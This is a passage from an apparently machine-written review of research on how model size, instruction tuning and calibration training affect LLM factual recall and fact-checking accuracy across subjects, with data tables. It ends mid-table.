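To fit the equation, the team asked 16 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from broad ones with millions of works to narrow ones with fewer than 50. A program looked up each reference and scored its title, authors, year and other details, subtracting points for contradictions. Model size and topic together explained 60% of the variation in reference quality across all the models, and 74% to 94% within individual model families.

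In the middle of the curve, the relationship is close to a straight line. A tenfold increase in size raised quality by about 0.22 in the Llama family and by similar amounts in Mistral and Gemma. A tenfold increase in the number of works on a topic raised quality by about 0.08. So if an 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.40 on a topic, one with 80 billion would score about 0.62. The smaller model would need about 600 times as many works on the topic to score that high.

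This doesn't mean that a tenfold larger model can recall facts 600 times rarer. Broad topics also contain more distinct facts, so the number of works on a topic is a poor measure of how often any one fact appears. The models could also choose which references to list, and would tend to pick the best known. Size makes less difference at either end of the curve, because a very small model invents nearly everything and a very good one has little room to improve.

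These are tests of recall. A model that judges a claim may recognise facts too rare for it to recall, so size might matter less for judging claims than for recall, or start to help at a smaller scale.

### Larger models on real claims

Gopher's results on FEVER suggest that size helps when a model judges claims from memory. With 15 worked examples and three equally common labels, accuracy rose steadily with size and reached 50% for the largest model. That model distinguished supported from refuted claims 78% of the time, though some of this accuracy may come from negating words, which often reveal the refuted claims in FEVER.

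Beyond about one billion parameters, however, larger Gopher models were no better at distinguishing refuted claims from those labelled "not enough information". They had apparently learned more facts without getting better at identifying claims they lacked the facts to judge. The labels may partly explain this, since "not enough information" depends on what Wikipedia contained, which a model can't determine from the claim alone.

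*Towards Automated Fact-Checking of Real-World Claims* (Sahitaj, Maab and colleagues, 2025) tested four Llama 3 models on 17,856 PolitiFact claims by public figures. The prompt gave the speaker, the context and one worked example per label, and the model had to reason before choosing a verdict. The team tested each model with and without search results, excluding those from well-known fact-checking sites.

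They also used three versions of PolitiFact's scale. The five-label version counts "Pants on Fire" as False. The three-label version groups True with Mostly True, and False with Mostly False. The two-label version also counts Half True as mostly true. The arrows in the table run from accuracy without search results to accuracy with them.

| Model | Five labels | Three labels | Two labels |
|---|---|---|---|
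| Always the most common label | 29.3% | 47.3% | 52.7% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 27.3% → 32.1% | 46.4% → 49.8% | 50.4% → 55.7% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 29.3% → 33.9% | 47.2% → 52.5% | 54.3% → 58.9% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 35.6% → 38.9% | 54.2% → 55.6% | 68.4% → 69.1% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 35.7% → 40.5% | 55.6% → 58.9% | 70.7% → 73.4% |

Without search results, the two smaller models did little or no better than always guessing the most common label. The 70-billion-parameter models did clearly better on all three scales. They also did better without search results than the 8-billion-parameter model did with them. But the best model chose the right label out of five only 40.5% of the time.

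The two-label results are inconsistent in a way that affects how much larger models appear to help. Without search results, the study's F1 scores rise only from 62.4% for the smallest model to 72.2% for the best. One of these scores, micro-F1, should equal accuracy when each claim gets exactly one label. It does on the other two scales but not on this one, so the two-label F1 scores may cover only one of the labels.

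If so, the smallest model gave the same verdict on about 80% or more of the claims and had a d' close to zero. Llama 3.1 70B had a d' of about 1. On this reading, the larger model was much better at telling true claims from false ones, rather than just having a different response bias.

The fairest comparison of sizes is between the two Llama 3.1 models, which were both trained on 15 trillion tokens. The 3-billion model is from a different release and was trained on only 9 trillion. Accuracy also depends on more than size, since Llama 3.3 did better in every test than the other 70-billion model, by up to 4.3 points.

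Some of the benefit of size may come from memorising the answers. The models' training data runs to December 2023 and the claims to January 2024, so PolitiFact had published almost all of its rulings on the claims before the cutoff. McKenzie and colleagues cite research in which a model ten times larger memorised roughly 19% more of its training data. A larger model may therefore remember more rulings as well as more about the subjects of the claims.

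This is less likely with newer claims. When run without thinking, the larger Aya-Expanse, Qwen3 and EuroLLM models still scored about 3 to 13 points higher than the smaller ones on the Community Notes claims from 2025.

### Whether larger models are better at judging their own confidence

A more accurate model could still be poor at recognising its mistakes. Shen had the eleven small models state a confidence from 0 to 100 with each answer, on TruthfulQA and a set of school science questions. Median confidence was between 80 and 100 for every model on both sets, so larger models weren't noticeably more cautious or confident.

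Their calibration still improved, meaning their stated confidence came closer to their accuracy. The usual measure is expected calibration error, which groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. A model that always states 90% confidence but is right 22% of the time has an error of 68 points, while a larger model that states the same confidence and is right 79% of the time has an error of 11. Shen's results follow this pattern. On TruthfulQA, the error fell from 63 points for the smallest Qwen2.5 to 13 for the largest, mostly because accuracy rose.

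Users can tell which answers to doubt only if the model states higher confidence when it is right than when it is wrong, and better calibration of this kind doesn't ensure that. On TruthfulQA, the AUC for telling right answers from wrong ones by confidence was 0.48 for the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 0.63 for the largest. Gemma 3 12B answered 89% of the science questions correctly, but its AUC was 0.51, about chance.

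Shen also looked for confidence thresholds above which a model's answers were safe to rely on, meaning that at most 20% were wrong. Only 3 of the 22 combinations of model and question set had such a threshold. Qwen2.5-14B's confidence passed its threshold on 44% of the TruthfulQA questions, and it got 14% of those wrong.

Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, found a similar pattern in larger models, with some exceptions. They tested twelve models on SimpleQA, and all were heavily overconfident. Because nearly all of the calibration error was overconfidence, adding a model's calibration error to its accuracy gives a rough estimate of its average stated confidence.

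| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Approximate average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small | 10.9% | 82.6 | 94% |
| Mistral Medium | 20.2% | 68.8 | 89% |
| Mistral Large | 28.7% | 64.2 | 93% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.4% | 68.1 | 88% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 12.0% | 58.5 | 71% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 17.6% | 49.0 | 67% |

The Mistral models' stated confidence was similar at all three sizes, as it was for Shen's models. But stated confidence was much lower for gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-V3.2, which were no more accurate than Llama, so confidence must also depend on training.

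Changing the prompt can greatly improve a model's stated confidence without making the model larger. Wu and colleagues use a score that depends on confidence as well as accuracy. A right answer scores its stated confidence s, and a wrong answer scores s + ln(1 − s), so a wrong answer loses about 0.5 points at 70% confidence and 3.6 at 99%. On this measure, gpt-oss-120b averaged −0.66 and Llama 3.3 averaged −2.97, even though Llama answered more questions correctly. When the team asked Llama for three possible answers with a probability for each, its score rose to −0.25 with little change in accuracy.

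Larger models aren't always better at scoring claims by confidence. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) used models to check answers that another model had written. A program split each answer into claims, the checking model scored each claim, and the program removed those that scored below a threshold. On short biographies, larger Llama models scored claims better than smaller ones, but size made no consistent difference for SmolLM2, and larger Qwen3 models did worse. A specialised checker with only 184 million parameters often matched or beat the language models.

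The checking models had a reference text that contained the relevant facts, so they relied less on facts learned in training. Gopher also gained little between 7.1 billion and 280 billion parameters when it was given the correct FEVER evidence. The search results in the PolitiFact study were less complete, which may be why size still helped there. Size seems to matter most when a model has to supply the facts itself.

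### Why commercial models are hard to compare by size

Companies often don't publish the sizes of their commercial models. Smith and colleagues therefore left closed models out of their equation, and Wu and colleagues looked for a trend only among models of known size. Readers can guess from names such as "mini" and "nano" which model in a family is smaller, but not by how much.

Even a published parameter count can be hard to interpret. Many newer models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only some of the parameters are active for each word fragment. In gpt-oss-120b, about 5 billion of the 117 billion parameters are active. It answered fewer SimpleQA questions correctly than Llama 3.3, which uses all of its 70 billion parameters. Whether the larger model was worse at recall therefore depends on whether size is measured by total or active parameters.

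Commercial models differ in training data, knowledge cutoff, later training and reasoning, as well as in size. Any of these differences could explain, for example, Grok-4.3's lead over Gemini 2.5 Flash on the Community Notes claims with thinking on.

These studies also don't include the strongest models available at the end of 2026, so their scores probably understate what current models can do. The newest models Wu and colleagues tested, for example, were from 2025. To measure the effect of size itself, researchers would need models that differ only in size, like the Gopher family, and a balanced set of true and false claims newer than the training data.

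## What instruction tuning adds and what it cannot add

Models of the same size can judge claims very differently, as Aya-Expanse-8B and Ministral-8B did on the Community Notes claims. Because such models also differ in pretraining, researchers have to compare the same pretrained model before and after instruction tuning to measure what the tuning adds.

### Holding out whole types of task

Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, compared a Google model of 137 billion parameters with an instruction-tuned version they called FLAN.

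The team sorted 62 existing datasets into 12 clusters by type of task, such as translation, sentiment analysis and answering trivia questions from memory. For each dataset, they wrote ten templates that turned its examples into instructions. A positive film review, for instance, could become a question about the reviewer's opinion or, in a few templates, a request to write a positive review. They then trained the model on all but one cluster and tested it on the one left out. They repeated this for other clusters, so every score comes from a model that had not been trained on that type of task.

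Some of the held-out tasks resemble judging a claim against evidence. In ANLI and RTE, the model decides whether one text follows from another (natural language inference). In BoolQ, it answers a yes-or-no question about a passage. TriviaQA tests recall instead. The table gives accuracy when the prompt contains no worked examples.

| Test | Guessing | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
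| ANLI, round 1 | 33.3% | 39.6% | 47.7% |
| ANLI, round 2 | 33.3% | 39.9% | 43.9% |
| ANLI, round 3 | 33.3% | 39.3% | 47.0% |
| RTE | 50.0% | 73.3% | 78.3% |
| BoolQ | 50.0% | 81.0% | 80.2% |
| TriviaQA | about 0% | 18.4% | 55.0% |

Tuning helped with inference, although accuracy on ANLI stayed below 50%. It didn't help with BoolQ, where the untuned Google model was already as good as FLAN. FLAN's large lead over GPT-3 on BoolQ therefore wasn't due to tuning.

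Instruction tuning tripled the model's accuracy on TriviaQA when the prompt had no worked examples. However, the untuned model scored 55.1% with ten examples in its prompt, almost the same as the tuned model's score with none. Ten examples can't supply the answers to a whole trivia test, so the model must have learned most of those answers in pretraining, and tuning made it produce them without examples.

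Accuracy on unseen tasks rose as the team added clusters to the training data, and it was still rising at seven. Removing the instructions from the same data lowered the average score on four held-out clusters from 55.2 to 37.3.

Instruction tuning substantially improved performance on unseen tasks in models with 68 and 137 billion parameters, but worsened it in models with 8 billion or fewer. The researchers suggest that the smaller models used all their capacity to learn the training tasks.

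### What better instructions meant

In FLAN, varying the wording of instructions by using ten templates per dataset instead of one made almost no difference. Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *The Flan Collection*, got larger gains by widening the mixture of tasks and formats.

Their collection has 1,836 tasks. Some training prompts are zero-shot, some are few-shot and some include a chain of thought. Practice in one format improved results in the others, though the team had expected it to worsen them, especially in small models. Making just 10% of the training prompts few-shot improved zero-shot results by more than 2%.

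The team also removed one component at a time from the training of a model with three billion parameters. Its zero-shot score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, was 50.3% with the full training mixture, 47.3% without few-shot prompts, and 41.7% without inverted tasks, such as writing a question to fit an answer. However, removing few-shot prompts slightly raised the zero-shot score on a set of hard reasoning tasks, from 26.2% to 27.6%.

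These results also suggest that eight billion parameters isn't a general threshold. Longpre and colleagues tested five sizes of Google's T5. As they added training tasks, scores on unseen tasks kept rising for every model except the smallest, which peaked before the full set.

All these experiments tested transfer to a new type of task, not to a new subject. A model that has practised translation and trivia may learn to follow the instruction "Say whether this claim is true" without learning anything about Oregon's exports. When FLAN was tested on ANLI, for example, the inference task was new to the model, but its pretraining data contained almost all the Wikipedia passages behind ANLI's first two rounds. To test transfer between subjects, researchers would have to hold out a subject, such as medicine, instead of a task.

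### Three reasons a truthfulness score can rise

A tuned model may score higher on truthfulness because it expresses knowledge it already had, declines to answer questions it used to get wrong, or has learned new facts. TruthfulQA's main score can't distinguish these explanations, but the share of answers that are both truthful and informative helps rule out the second.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports both figures for InstructGPT. OpenAI's contractors wrote answers to users' requests, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked alternative answers, and the team trained a second model to predict the rankings. Finally, the team used reinforcement learning to adjust GPT-3 towards answers that the second model scored highly. For InstructGPT, they also mixed pretraining text into this last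 stage.

The default prompt in the table contains six unrelated questions with answers. The cautious prompt replaces them with an instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain.

| Training of the largest GPT-3 | Default: true | Default: true and informative | Cautious: true | Cautious: true and informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.4% | 25.1% | 57.0% | 22.6% |
| Imitation of written answers | 51.5% | 27.1% | 66.5% | 25.7% |
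| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 75.5% | 75.2% | 87.9% | 38.2% |
| The same, with pretraining text | 71.2% | 68.9% | 81.5% | 49.4% |

Imitation raised truthfulness by 23 points with the default prompt, but 21 of those points came from answers that conveyed nothing, so its main effect was to make the model abstain more often. In contrast, almost all of the truthful answers from the model trained with reinforcement learning were also informative.

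The cautious prompt then made that model abstain far too much. The share of false answers fell from 24.5% to 12.1%, but the share of truthful, informative answers fell by 37 points, about three times as much.

The gain from reinforcement learning probably didn't come from new knowledge. After the same training, the smallest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, gave truthful and informative answers to 52.4% of the questions. That was twice as many as the untuned GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, though the small model is very unlikely to have known more. When pretraining text was mixed in, the small model's score fell to 28.5%, although more training on ordinary text shouldn't have removed much knowledge. The scores seem to depend heavily on how a model answers.

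The gains may also depend on whether people or models score the answers. Ouyang and colleagues describe the ratings as human in one place and as the output of specially trained models in another. Sun's results suggest that an automatic judge could have inflated the gain by favouring InstructGPT's style of answering.

The training did less for tasks closer to checking a claim. Zero-shot accuracy on RTE rose from 56.3% for GPT-3 to 66.8% for InstructGPT, but the score on DROP, which often requires working with numbers in a passage, fell from 27.5 to 15.2. InstructGPT also tended to accept false premises. When someone asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it listed several theories before mentioning that no evidence supported them. The team thinks the training data contained too few requests with false premises, and suspects that rewarding the humility contractors preferred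 taught the model to hedge on easy questions.

Lin and colleagues later concluded that fine-tuning, prompting and retrieval improved TruthfulQA scores more efficiently than increasing model size alone. That conclusion is reasonable given the scores, but it doesn't mean that these methods add facts to a model.

### Copying a stronger model's style

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested whether tuning a weak model on a stronger model's answers makes it more knowledgeable. They trained Meta's LLaMA models on ChatGPT's output. One version used a broad collection of conversations that people had posted online. Another used 6,000 short factual questions and answers that ChatGPT had written in the style of a test called Natural Questions.

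Crowd workers rated about 70% of the broad imitators' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. The models had copied ChatGPT's use of lists and its confident tone, but the table shows that they recalled fewer facts than before. It lists scores on Natural Questions, where ChatGPT scored 31.

| Extra training | LLaMA, 7 billion | LLaMA, 13 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad conversations | 10 | 15 |
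| Short factual questions | 22 | 27 |

The drop in scores doesn't prove that the models forgot anything, because the scoring required an exact match with a short reference answer. A chatty reply could fail even if it was right.

The gain from training on factual questions also has several possible explanations. Gudibande and colleagues argue that fine-tuning mainly teaches a model to extract knowledge it already contains, which fits FLAN's result on TriviaQA. But some of the 6,000 ChatGPT answers used for training could have contained facts that the test asked about. The study also describes the test as zero-shot in one place and as having three worked examples in another, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from learning the format.

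### Training on facts the model doesn't know

Gudibande and colleagues warn that training on unfamiliar facts could teach a model to guess. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) tested this by finding out which answers a model could already give, then varying the share of new answers in its training data. The model learned the new answers much more slowly than the others. Once it had learned them, it became more likely to invent answers.

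*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) interprets this as forgetting, which researchers can measure by testing the model on known facts that they left out of training. However, *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) points out that a model that appears to have forgotten a fact might still recognise it but fail to produce it, or might word a correct answer in a way that the scoring misses. Recognising the fact may be enough to judge whether a claim is true.

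Part of the damage may be reversible. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, found that models fine-tuned on 1,920 examples did up to 14% worse at answering questions from memory than models fine-tuned on 240. Up to 90% of the parameter changes didn't improve the models' knowledge, and undoing such changes could raise their scores. Ordinary instruction tuning can also weaken recall. *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall* (2026) reports that base models can recall facts better than their instruction-tuned counterparts.

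In *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models*, Porwal and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-2-7B-chat on 1,260 questions and answers about Lamini, a software library that was probably too new to be in the model's pretraining data. The trained model answered about 80% of the test questions correctly, but these closely resembled the training questions.

The team then tested 39 names of functions and settings from the library. The purpose of 23 was easy to guess from the name, as with "add_data", while the other 16 were less obvious. Each name had to pass one test before going on to the next.

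| Test | Guessable names | Uncommon names |
|---|---|---|
| Describe what the name refers to | 20 of 23 | 3 of 16 |
| Produce the name from a description of its use | 9 of 20 | 0 of 3 |
| Pick the name from several similar ones | 1 of 9 | none left to test |

The study's headline result, that the model retrieved 0% of the uncommon names, is based on only three names. A model that could retrieve half of such names would still miss all three one time in eight. The first test gives stronger evidence, because the model could describe only 3 of the 16 uncommon names. The last test is also informative, because the model got one of the nine names right, while guessing would get about two with four alternatives to each correct name.

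A small training set and a method that adjusted only 1.16% of the parameters may have contributed to these failures. The model may also have learned each fact in one direction and been tested on retrieving it in the other. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites earlier work in which training a model on "A is B" didn't teach it that "B is A".

Other experiments suggest that a model can learn a fact without being able to retrieve it in every situation. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026), models given identical training on new facts differed in how well they retrieved them, depending on whether they had already practised answering various forms of request. Even a little practice helped a model retrieve facts it had never seen in those forms.

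Fine-tuning can therefore add facts if developers design it for that purpose. Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) also limited the side effects in *InstructReplay*. They recorded a model's answers to general instructions before training it on new facts, then kept it close to those answers during training. The model learned the facts as well as with standard fine-tuning, but its average score on five general benchmarks fell by 2.4 points instead of 28.1. Ordinary instruction tuning has a different purpose, and there is still good evidence that it adds little knowledge.

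### Training a model to know when to abstain

Developers can instead train a model to recognise what it hasn't learned. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) describes one approach, which is to remove from the training answers any claims that the base model hasn't learned. The model then trains on fewer examples of stating things it has no basis for.

Another approach is to reward accurate confidence. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, trained a Qwen3 model with four billion parameters to state a confidence p, between 0 and 1, with each answer. A right answer earned 2p − p² and a wrong one earned −p². If the model's real chance of being right is q, its average reward is

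2pq − p²

which is highest when p equals q. The model therefore earns most by stating its real chance of being right.

An earlier version of the training failed. Each prompt stated a required level of confidence, t, and a wrong answer lost t/(1 − t) points, so that answering would score better on average than abstaining only when q was above t. But the model's abstention rate barely changed with t, and the model abstained too often even when wrong answers carried no penalty.

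The team trained the successful version only on mathematics, then tested it on SimpleQA's factual questions. For the last row of the table, they counted answers with confidence below 50% as abstentions.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy if it answers everything | 6.2% | 5.8% |
| AUC for telling right answers from wrong ones by confidence | 0.561 | 0.704 |
| Wrong answers withheld or right answers given | 14.2% | 54.0% |

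The model had no more factual knowledge than before, but its confidence became much more informative. Its AUC was higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.556, even though Gemini answered 54.5% of the questions correctly. This is good evidence that a model can learn to express uncertainty without learning more facts, and that this skill can carry over from mathematics to factual questions. The team didn't report how a model with ordinary mathematics training did on SimpleQA, so some of the improvement might come from that training alone.

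The trained model was still far from reliable. The last row implies that it gave confident wrong answers to 40% to 46% of the questions, down from at least 80%. Because it could answer so few questions correctly, abstaining every time would have scored 94% on that measure.

The same 50% threshold wouldn't work for true-or-false verdicts. A well-calibrated model with no information about a claim should assign 50% probability to each verdict, so its verdict would never fall below the threshold. A developer would have to set the threshold above 50% to make such a model abstain.

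## Whether gains carry from one subject to another

Training a small Qwen3 model on mathematics problems taught it to state its confidence more accurately on general factual questions. Most studies report how accurate models are in each subject, but few report how much a method improves accuracy in each one, so it is hard to tell how often gains carry between subjects like this.

A method's gain in a subject is accuracy with the method minus accuracy without it. In this invented example, two new prompts raise average accuracy by the same amount.

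| Subject | Plain prompt | Prompt A | Gain | Prompt B | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 80% | 86% | +6 | 92% | +12 |
| Medicine | 50% | 56% | +6 | 50% | 0 |
| Average | 65% | 71% | +6 | 71% | +6 |

Prompt A raises accuracy by the same number of points on trivia and medicine, so its gain carries from one to the other, while prompt B's gain doesn't carry at all. With prompt A, the model remains 30 points less accurate on medicine than on trivia, so someone who saw only those scores might wrongly conclude that the prompt doesn't help there. Prompt A does remove a smaller share of the errors on medicine, 12% compared with 30% on trivia.

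A few experiments have measured gains in two subjects. When GPT-3.5 wrote down a relevant fact before judging a claim, d' rose by about 0.7 on climate claims and 0.5 on health claims, but the estimates are too noisy to tell those gains apart. On the Community Notes claims, thinking raised Grok-4.3's scores on politics and finance and lowered Qwen3-32B's on both. The FLAN experiments measured gains on new types of task rather than new subjects.

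### Recall in different subjects

Jackson and colleagues measured performance levels rather than gains. Their benchmark, AA-Omniscience, sorts 6,000 recall questions into six domains. Its index is 100(c − i)/n, where c is the number of right answers, i the number of wrong answers, and n the number of questions. In November 2025, three of the 36 models scored above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest overall score, 4.8, and led in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 led in business, and xAI's Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. Smaller models were also stronger in some subjects than others. Grok 4 Fast, for example, ranked seventh in science, engineering and mathematics but sixteenth overall.

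A model can lead a domain because it answers more questions correctly or because it is better at abstaining when it would be wrong. Overall, Grok 4 and GPT-5 answered 39% of questions correctly, compared with 36% for Claude 4.1 Opus, but they scored lower because they gave more wrong answers. Narrow leads could also be due to chance, since an index like Claude's has a standard error of about 2.6 points in an average domain of about 1,000 questions.

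These scores can't show whether models are better in one domain than another. Jackson and colleagues tested candidate questions on models from several laboratories and used the results to keep the set difficult. If models were better at business than at law, this filter would tend to remove more business questions and so hide the difference. The team's chart of results by domain also rescales the scores within each domain, so readers can use it to rank models in law but not to compare law with business.

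Recall has improved quickly since then. Earlier in 2026, Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* listed GPT-5.5 as the most accurate model on AA-Omniscience, at 57%. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy or were already public, added new ones and corrected faulty ones, so newer scores aren't comparable with older ones. On the revised set, Artificial Analysis gives Google's Gemini 4 Argon the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. This rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model didn't answer correctly. These figures combine all six domains, so models could have improved overall but barely improved in one domain.

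Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Know2Guess*, also measured levels and found much larger differences between subjects. They gave nine open-weight models 1,080 test questions from five domains. About a fifth of the questions have no known answer, because they concern invented people and events or leave out necessary information. A model's score is the share of questions it answered correctly or rightly declined to answer.

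| Domain | Qwen3.5-9B | Mistral Small 3.2 (24 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | 0.72 | 0.31 |
| Science | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Trivia | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| Questions needing several steps | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Medicine | 0.25 | 0.24 |

Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.25 on medicine. If it abstained on 92% of the unanswerable medical questions, as it did across all domains, that score means it answered only about 8% of the answerable ones correctly. But the fault may lie in the questions. Each domain comes from a different earlier dataset, and some of those datasets were multiple-choice. The commonsense example that Meng and colleagues print lists five options. Their medical example, about chronic alcoholism, asks "all the following may be seen in the liver except what?" without listing the findings, yet the model had to reply "Chronic hepatitis". If many of the medical questions have this flaw, a specialist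 would fail them too.

Mistral's low score on commonsense is also suspicious. It implies that the model answered roughly 16% of the answerable questions correctly, slightly below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. The order of the domains therefore depends partly on the format of the questions and on how each model replied to them.

### Four sets of claims, two of them about climate

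In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) tested how well nine systems judge whether claims are true, and their results include both performance levels and gains. They used AVeriTeC, SciFact and two sets of climate claims, ClimateCheck and ClimateFEVER. ClimateCheck takes its claims from social media and its evidence from scientific abstracts, while ClimateFEVER takes its evidence from Wikipedia.

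The table gives macro-F1 in percent for most of the systems. The word-count classifier uses only which words a claim contains. Longformer is a small language model that was also given only the claim. The team trained both separately on each dataset's claims. SANCTUARY and AIC CTU are complete systems that find their own evidence, and they took the top two places in a 2025 contest based on AVeriTeC.

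| System | AVeriTeC | SciFact | ClimateCheck | ClimateFEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 23 | 33 | 33 | 22 |
| Word-count classifier, claim only | 37 | 40 | 59 | 37 |
| Longformer, claim only | 38 | 44 | 61 | 29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, claim only | 29 | 39 | 47 | 30 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, claim only | 43 | 39 | 45 | 17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, with search results | 43 | 45 | 32 | 35 |
| SANCTUARY | 48 | 70 | 31 | 39 |
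| AIC CTU | 37 | 48 | 29 | 34 |

SANCTUARY was by far the best system on SciFact, with a macro-F1 of 0.70, but it did worse on ClimateCheck. Its reported macro-F1 there was 0.31, about the same as random labels. That figure is inconsistent with its published F1 scores for the three ClimateCheck labels (0.71, 0.45 and 0.37), which average 0.51. Even 0.51 is lower than the score of a classifier that only counted words.

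That classifier had an advantage because it had trained on ClimateCheck's own claims and labels, so the comparison reflects the benefit of that training as well as how poorly the other systems transferred. A change of subject can't be the whole explanation either, because the word-count classifier beat random labels by 27 points on ClimateCheck but by only 15 on ClimateFEVER, and both sets are about climate. AVeriTeC includes six climate claims, and SANCTUARY's accuracy on them was 83%, compared with 71% on the whole set. Six claims are too few to prove anything, but they give no sign that climate itself was the problem.

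Comparing the two Llama models gives the gain from a larger model on each dataset. The arrows go from the 8-billion-parameter model to the 70-billion-parameter model in the claim-only setting.

| Dataset | Accuracy | F1, supported | F1, refuted | F1, not enough information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVeriTeC | 31% → 64% | 0.49 → 0.64 | 0.35 → 0.76 | 0.18 → 0.23 |
| SciFact | 46% → 47% | 0.58 → 0.64 | 0.18 → 0.41 | 0.40 → 0.13 |
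| ClimateCheck | 53% → 54% | 0.64 → 0.72 | 0.30 → 0.50 | 0.48 → 0.12 |
| ClimateFEVER | 39% → 24% | 0.54 → 0.29 | 0.22 → 0.30 | 0.39 → 0.11 |

The 33-point accuracy gain on AVeriTeC doesn't carry to any other dataset. On SciFact and ClimateCheck, however, the larger model did better on both supported and refuted claims, but much worse on those labelled "not enough information". As on FEVER, a model can't determine that label from the claim alone. Some of the improvement on the other two labels may come from the larger model giving definite verdicts more often. Still, it may well have judged these scientific claims better without this showing in its accuracy.

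The exception is ClimateFEVER, where the larger model labelled more than 85% of claims "refuted", although fewer than 20% of them have that label. Usmanova and colleagues suggest that the model tends to treat any claim about climate as false, but it did well on supported claims in ClimateCheck, which are also about climate. The difference in prompts could have caused the bias, since the team left out the step-by-step reasoning for ClimateFEVER. A milder bias towards "refuted" would have helped on AVeriTeC, where about 60% of claims have that label.

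A second gain, from better evidence, looks much more even across datasets. When the team replaced the search results with gold evidence, which annotators had chosen, both Llama models became 14 to 22 points more accurate on every dataset. Compared with giving the models the claim alone, however, gold evidence helped on only three of the four datasets, where it raised accuracy by about 18 to 42 points. On ClimateCheck, the search results had lowered accuracy by 19 to 24 points from the claim-only level. Gold evidence recovered only part of that loss, leaving both models roughly 4 to 10 points below that level.

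A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, gained less from gold evidence. The team tested it on small samples of 63 AVeriTeC claims and 55 ClimateCheck claims. Adding gold evidence to the claim raised its accuracy from 81% to 87% on AVeriTeC, a difference of four claims, and from 69% to 71% on ClimateCheck, a difference of one claim.

### Trained fact-checkers outside their subject

Karisani and Ji (2024), in *Fact Checking Beyond Training Set*, isolated the effect of subject better by training and testing within the same dataset. They used an automatic classifier to sort claims from many fact-checking websites into politics, business, arts, "sensitive subjects" such as violent deaths, and a miscellaneous group. They then trained a system on labelled claims from one group and tested it on others. The system combined a retriever that finds evidence with a reader that chooses the verdict.

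In the first experiment, a system trained on politics did worse on miscellaneous claims than one trained on miscellaneous claims, and the same happened in reverse. Both the retriever and the reader lost accuracy outside their training subject.

However, much of what the reader learned carried over. The next table shows gains calculated from the reader's macro-F1 when it was given the right evidence. Before this training, the reader had learned only the general task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

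| Test subject | Before training on claims | After training on political claims | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arts | 0.443 | 0.624 | +0.181 |
| Business | 0.446 | 0.601 | +0.155 |
| Sensitive subjects | 0.451 | 0.640 | +0.189 |

Political claims can't have taught the reader much about the arts, but they could have taught it the dataset's unusual way of using labels. The original websites used 179 different ratings, and Karisani and Ji counted only "True" as supported and treated every other rating as refuted. A claim that a website had rated mostly true would therefore count as refuted. A reader can learn this rule from claims about any subject.

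A prompted model isn't trained on claims from one particular subject, so it can't have the same drop in accuracy when it moves to another, but its accuracy can still vary between subjects. With four worked examples in its prompt, GPT-3 had a macro-F1 of 0.46 on arts, 0.53 on sensitive subjects and 0.54 on business. The trained system scored between 0.57 and 0.61 on these subjects without training on any of them, and up to 0.65 when it was adapted using unlabelled claims from the new subject. On arts, where 91% of claims are labelled "refuted", always giving that answer would have scored 0.48, slightly better than GPT-3. Karisani and Ji counted any reply they couldn't interpret as "refuted", which may have affected GPT-3's scores.

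A strong prompted model can now match or beat a small trained one, even on the subject the small one was trained on. Claude Opus 4.8 was not trained on the datasets and was given no evidence. It had a macro-F1 of 60 on its sample of ClimateCheck, about the same as the Longformer trained on that dataset. On AVeriTeC it scored 69, compared with Longformer's 38, although Claude may have memorised some of the verdicts, since all the claims date from 2021 or earlier.

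### Missing knowledge, label conventions and wording cues

A method can fail in a new subject because the model lacks the facts, because the new dataset uses its labels differently, or because the method relied on wording patterns that the new dataset doesn't share, and each problem needs a different remedy.

Giving a model facts it lacks should help most in the subjects it knows least about. In *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most*, She, Deng and colleagues (2026) measured this gain within medicine alone. They gave Qwen2.5-32B 500 multiple-choice questions from each of three sets, first without documents and then with five retrieved ones. MedQA contains questions from the American medical licensing exam, MMLU-Pro covers health and biology more broadly, and MedXpertQA contains specialist questions with ten options each. The last column shows how well the model's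 confidence, measured as the gap in probability between its top two options, separated its right answers from its wrong ones.

| Question set | Accuracy without documents | Gain from documents | AUC of confidence |
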